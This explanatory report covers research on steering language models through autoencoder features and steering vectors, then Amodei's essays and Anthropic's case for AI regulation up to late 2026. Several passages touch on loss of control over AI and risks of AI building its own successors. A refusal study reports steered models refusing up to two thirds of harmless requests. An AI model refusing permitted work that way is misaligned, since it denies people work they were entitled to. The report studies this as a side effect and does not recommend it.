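| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

Anti-abortion answers ranged over 70.2 points and anti-immigration answers over 35.15, so the side effect was half as large as the intended effect. With five similar prompts about immigration, the side effect on abortion answers was 44% of the intended effect. Steering the anti-abortion feature produced a ratio of 43% (21.6 to 50). These comparisons are rough because nobody matched the strength of the prompts to that of the steering, but they provide no evidence that prompting was more precise.

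The prompts may have had side effects because political opinions are correlated. Prompting a model to answer as someone who opposes abortion could reasonably also lead it to favor less immigration, and a feature for anti-abortion views might carry the same association. This explanation fits most of the table but not the first row, where strong support for abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than moderate support did. It also doesn't explain the link between gender and age on BBQ. Durmus and colleagues left open which method was better.

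### Later tests of autoencoder features

In November 2024, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They found candidate features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, amplified them, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals, without relying on feature labels. They set its activity to a fixed value of 10 or 12, so these settings are not comparable with Anthropic's factors. The table gives refusals on WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and accuracy on MMLU.

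| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% |
| Written safety instruction | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% |

Choosing a feature by its effect solved the labelling problem, and steering worked, but it still had side effects. At the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of harmless requests and lost almost half its accuracy on MMLU. The researchers found no refusals among its MMLU answers, so refusals did not explain the lost accuracy. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, so the problem was not specific to the refusal feature.

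Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made a much broader comparison, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Another language model gave each answer 0 to 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, while steering with autoencoder features averaged 0.165. The researchers attributed the low score partly to poor labels, and then chose new features according to how well they detected each concept in labelled text. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. This strongly supports Anthropic's point that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what it does.

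### Steering without an autoencoder

Directions for steering can also come from labelled examples instead of features. To make a steering vector, researchers record the model's internal states on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not, then derive a direction from the difference. Anthropic's October study did not test this method. Templeton and colleagues had tried it informally on seven concepts, using only one or two examples of each kind, and found that it matched features on two concepts and failed on five. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, and the simplest version, which subtracts one average state from the other, scored 0.239. It beat autoencoder features but was still far behind prompting.

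Steering vectors did better on social bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 pairs of BBQ examples per vector, and applied the vectors to the small model Mistral 7B. Steering raised accuracy on separate BBQ questions by an average of 12.8 points, compared with 8.9 for an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes. On religion, however, the instruction did better by 7.7 points. Steering lowered MMLU accuracy from 50.7% to 46.8%, while the instruction lowered it to 34.4%.

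The vectors had an advantage on BBQ because they came from the same benchmark, but they also beat prompting on a separate bias test, with an average gain of 8.3 points against 5.2. The damage from one sentence about fairness is suspiciously large, though. Phi-3 Mini lost less than a point on MMLU when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a safety instruction. Mistral 7B may perform poorly with added instructions, in which case the comparison overstates steering's advantage.

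Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found that switching off autoencoder features reduced racial bias on a simple task but had almost no effect on realistic ones. In the simple task, they asked Gemma 2 models to invent patients with a given condition. When the condition was cocaine abuse, 88% of the invented patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off a feature associated with Black patients lowered it to 46%. The researchers then gave the models real hospital notes and written pain cases, changing only the patient's race. Switching off seven to nine race-related features barely changed the answers, while an instruction to ignore race reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggested that in complex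 cases a model may mix race with medical concepts, so that race is not confined to a small set of features.

The same feature was more useful for finding bias than for removing it. In hospital notes, it was active on mentions of Black patients, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers turned it up, the share of patients classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Neither model's stated reasoning mentioned race.

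## Amodei's essay on AI's benefits and the company's case for regulation

Four days before Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what the world might gain if people brought AI's risks under control. He said he usually spoke about the risks because markets would deliver most of the benefits anyway, and because an AI company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist. He wrote about the benefits this time because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

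### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei wrote about "powerful AI", a term he preferred to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as a person. His definition is more demanding, requiring AI to be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. The AI can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment or staff, and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

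He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. To estimate its effect, he borrowed the notion of marginal returns from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps only where a lack of intelligence is the obstacle. He listed five other possible obstacles:

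- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and people take time to reply.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and clinical trial rules slow down technologies that already work.
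- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Of these limits, only the physical laws are absolute. Given time, intelligence can get around some of the others, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

### A century of biology in ten years

The most developed part of the essay is on biology, a field Amodei has worked in. He claimed that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

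Amodei then argued that a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries occur. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. Biologists, for example, had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Because most of the discoveries are independent, a large population of AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guessed that this would make discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

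That last step also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If major discoveries drive exactly half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, biology as a whole would advance 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei held that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries, which would avoid this problem. Scientists who succeed once also tend to get better laboratories and more money for their next attempt, which could also explain his evidence about talent.

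Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because extra researchers cannot shorten every step. Animal experiments take months, laboratories take time to build, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. These delays set a minimum length for each project but do not limit how many projects can run at once, so he was more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years than to 100 in one.

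Amodei imagined that AI could help prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, reduce cancer by 95% or more, and extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He expected similar progress against mental illness. He was not very worried that clinical trials would cause delays, because he thought they were slow mainly when drugs barely worked, and regulators had approved Covid vaccines in nine months. He had become more concerned by June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation, and warned that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it.

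### Poverty, government and work

Amodei was less confident about poverty, where corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments matter more than a lack of ideas. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Only the upper end of that range is plausible, because 20% growth from his starting figure of about $2,000 a person gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The ten-year figure is close to China's level, but population growth would delay reaching it.

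Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He expected people to stay employed for some time by doing whatever AI did relatively badly, but thought AI would eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy no longer made sense. He mentioned a universal basic income as one part of an answer and admitted he did not have the rest.

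### The entente and its critics

Amodei did not expect democracy to win by default, so he proposed an "entente", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would find it better to accept the bargain than to compete.

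The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that this was a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thought so because he expected developers to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He argued that if the West raced, China would too, and both would neglect safety.

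He proposed that each country instead act out of self-interest and set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. They could not release AGI until they could quantify its risk, as nuclear engineers do for a meltdown. Readers pointed out that any controllable system counts as a tool under this definition, however independently it acts, so the proposal comes close to telling developers to build AI safely. A controllable assistant could also help someone build an uncontrollable one.

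Much of the dispute depends on one probability. The chance of a lasting AI tyranny run by people can be written as:

P(tyranny) = P(people keep control of AI) × P(tyranny, if they keep control)

Suppose both sides put the last term at 50%. Someone who is 90% sure that people will keep control sees a 45% chance of tyranny and has good reason to want democracies to lead. Who leads hardly matters to someone who thinks people have only a 10% chance of keeping control, because that person sees a 5% chance of tyranny and a 90% chance that people lose control, which would be worse.

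*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection, that Amodei overlooks the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. This objection holds even if AI proves easy to control. Amodei offered rivals a share of the benefits, but only after the coalition had gained the power to defeat them, and the Chinese government could reasonably see that as a threat.

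### What the January 2026 sequel changed

Amodei came closest to answering in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies stopped, autocracies would carry on, and that nobody could enforce an agreement. He did move some way towards his critics, however. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but he now proposed that it deny China chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. This plan still relies on chip controls working, and it does not help if the control problem takes decades to solve.

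Amodei also said democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. The first essay had dealt mainly with abuses by autocracies.

Amodei later became much more pessimistic about jobs. He repeated a 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In 2024 he had relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people can still trade profitably with someone who is better at everything. He now doubted that it would protect workers, because if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could outweigh the gain from trading with them.

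Amodei also changed his mind about AI that builds better AI. In a footnote to "Machines of Loving Grace", he expected this to matter less than people imagined. In the sequel, he wrote that this feedback loop had already begun at Anthropic, and that models might build their successors without human help within one or two years. He feared that whoever was ahead at that point could become impossible to catch.

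### The forecasts in December 2026

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. AI now meets parts of his definition, which included proving unsolved theorems as an example. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that, in papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

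The definition also requires powerful AI to be more skilled than the most capable people at computer tasks lasting up to weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed fewer than half of the long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person hours. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress would probably produce powerful AI. His earliest date had also been one to two years away in October 2024, twenty months before, although capabilities had risen enormously since then.

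It is too soon to judge the biology forecast, because its five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. Anthropic's report of a new enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats is an encouraging sign, since Amodei's argument depends on such discoveries becoming more frequent. But he also writes that CRISPR went unused as a gene editor for decades after biologists first noticed it. The new system will count as one of the major discoveries he describes only if someone turns it into a tool.

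### The case for regulation within eighteen months

Most of the benefits Amodei hoped for in his essay depended on governments and companies first avoiding a catastrophe. On 31 October 2024, Anthropic set out what it wanted from governments in *The case for targeted regulation*.

California's legislature had recently approved such a bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of where people used them. Anthropic had viewed the bill positively overall but thought it imperfect. It also disagreed with regulating AI by use, because a general chatbot can write code, summarise documents or help with a weapon, and nobody can list every use in advance.

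Anthropic based its deadline on the speed of progress. It cited the rise in coding scores and in scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The best score on GPQA's hardest section had risen from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to human experts' 81.2%. The UK AI Safety Institute had found that some models answered science questions as well as people with PhDs. Anthropic's testers reported that models could already help with many tasks in cyberattacks.

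The exam results were good evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence of danger, since answering exam questions is not the same as making a weapon. Anthropic admitted that models still gave relatively little help with weapons beyond what people could get from existing software and the internet. It worried that this help was growing fast, and it was largely right. According to Amodei, the company's measurements by mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple someone's chance of success in several relevant areas.

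Anthropic asked for three things. The first was transparency, which meant that companies would have to publish safety policies like Anthropic's, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and someone would have to check that these were accurate. The second was an incentive to make those policies good, since a company could otherwise publish a very weak one. Anthropic did not settle on a method but suggested that regulators might set standards or specify the threats each policy must address. The third was simplicity, because pointless rules could turn people against the necessary ones.

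Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would apply uniformly and could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity. But it doubted that Congress would act in time, so it supported state laws as a backstop that a federal law could later override.

Anthropic answered the objection that regulation would slow innovation by arguing that good tests would quickly clear harmless models, that safety research had often helped its other work, and that better security would protect trade secrets. It accepted that regulation would impose some burden but didn't estimate how much. Its own experience suggests the burden is noticeable, since Amodei later put the cost of screening for biological weapons at close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

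### Who benefits from the rules

Critics of such proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the chip maker Nvidia had responded to Amodei's calls for more regulation by warning against "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic described policies like its own as a prototype for regulation, and a law on that model would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. But Anthropic also asked for rules that neither favoured nor penalised models with downloadable weights, and it worked to exempt smaller companies from the state laws it supported. Nvidia had its own interest too, since Amodei wanted to stop the sale of advanced chips to China. The charge of regulatory capture would be strongest against a law that let leading companies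 write their own standards, and the laws that followed came fairly close to that.

### What existed by 30 April 2026

When the eighteen months ended, Congress had passed no law of the kind Anthropic wanted. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about serious incidents. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Amodei says a third, SB 315 in Illinois, passed in early 2026. The European Union had adopted its AI Act before Anthropic's appeal, and the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

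U.S. states had thus supplied much of the transparency but little of the second element. Under SB 53, a developer can comply with a weak plan as long as it publishes and follows the plan, which is the problem Anthropic had described in 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

### June 2026

By June, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. He defended it as the right policy for 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could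 speed up the others. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, as it can with aircraft, but only because of those risks and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic had not asked for the government to have this power in October 2024.

The federal government was already moving in that direction. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers could then volunteer their unreleased models for review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing but created the kind of measurement a licensing system would need.

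Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by federal officials (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

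Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated both cases as proof that the voluntary programme was really compulsory. That seems to describe the government's behaviour correctly, though the ban on Fable 5 rested on export law, not the order. The government had shown that it could block a release, a power Amodei wanted it to have, but without the independent testing and limits he had proposed alongside it.

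In early August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Anthropic's first request in 2024 had been for safety thresholds and test results that the public could read.
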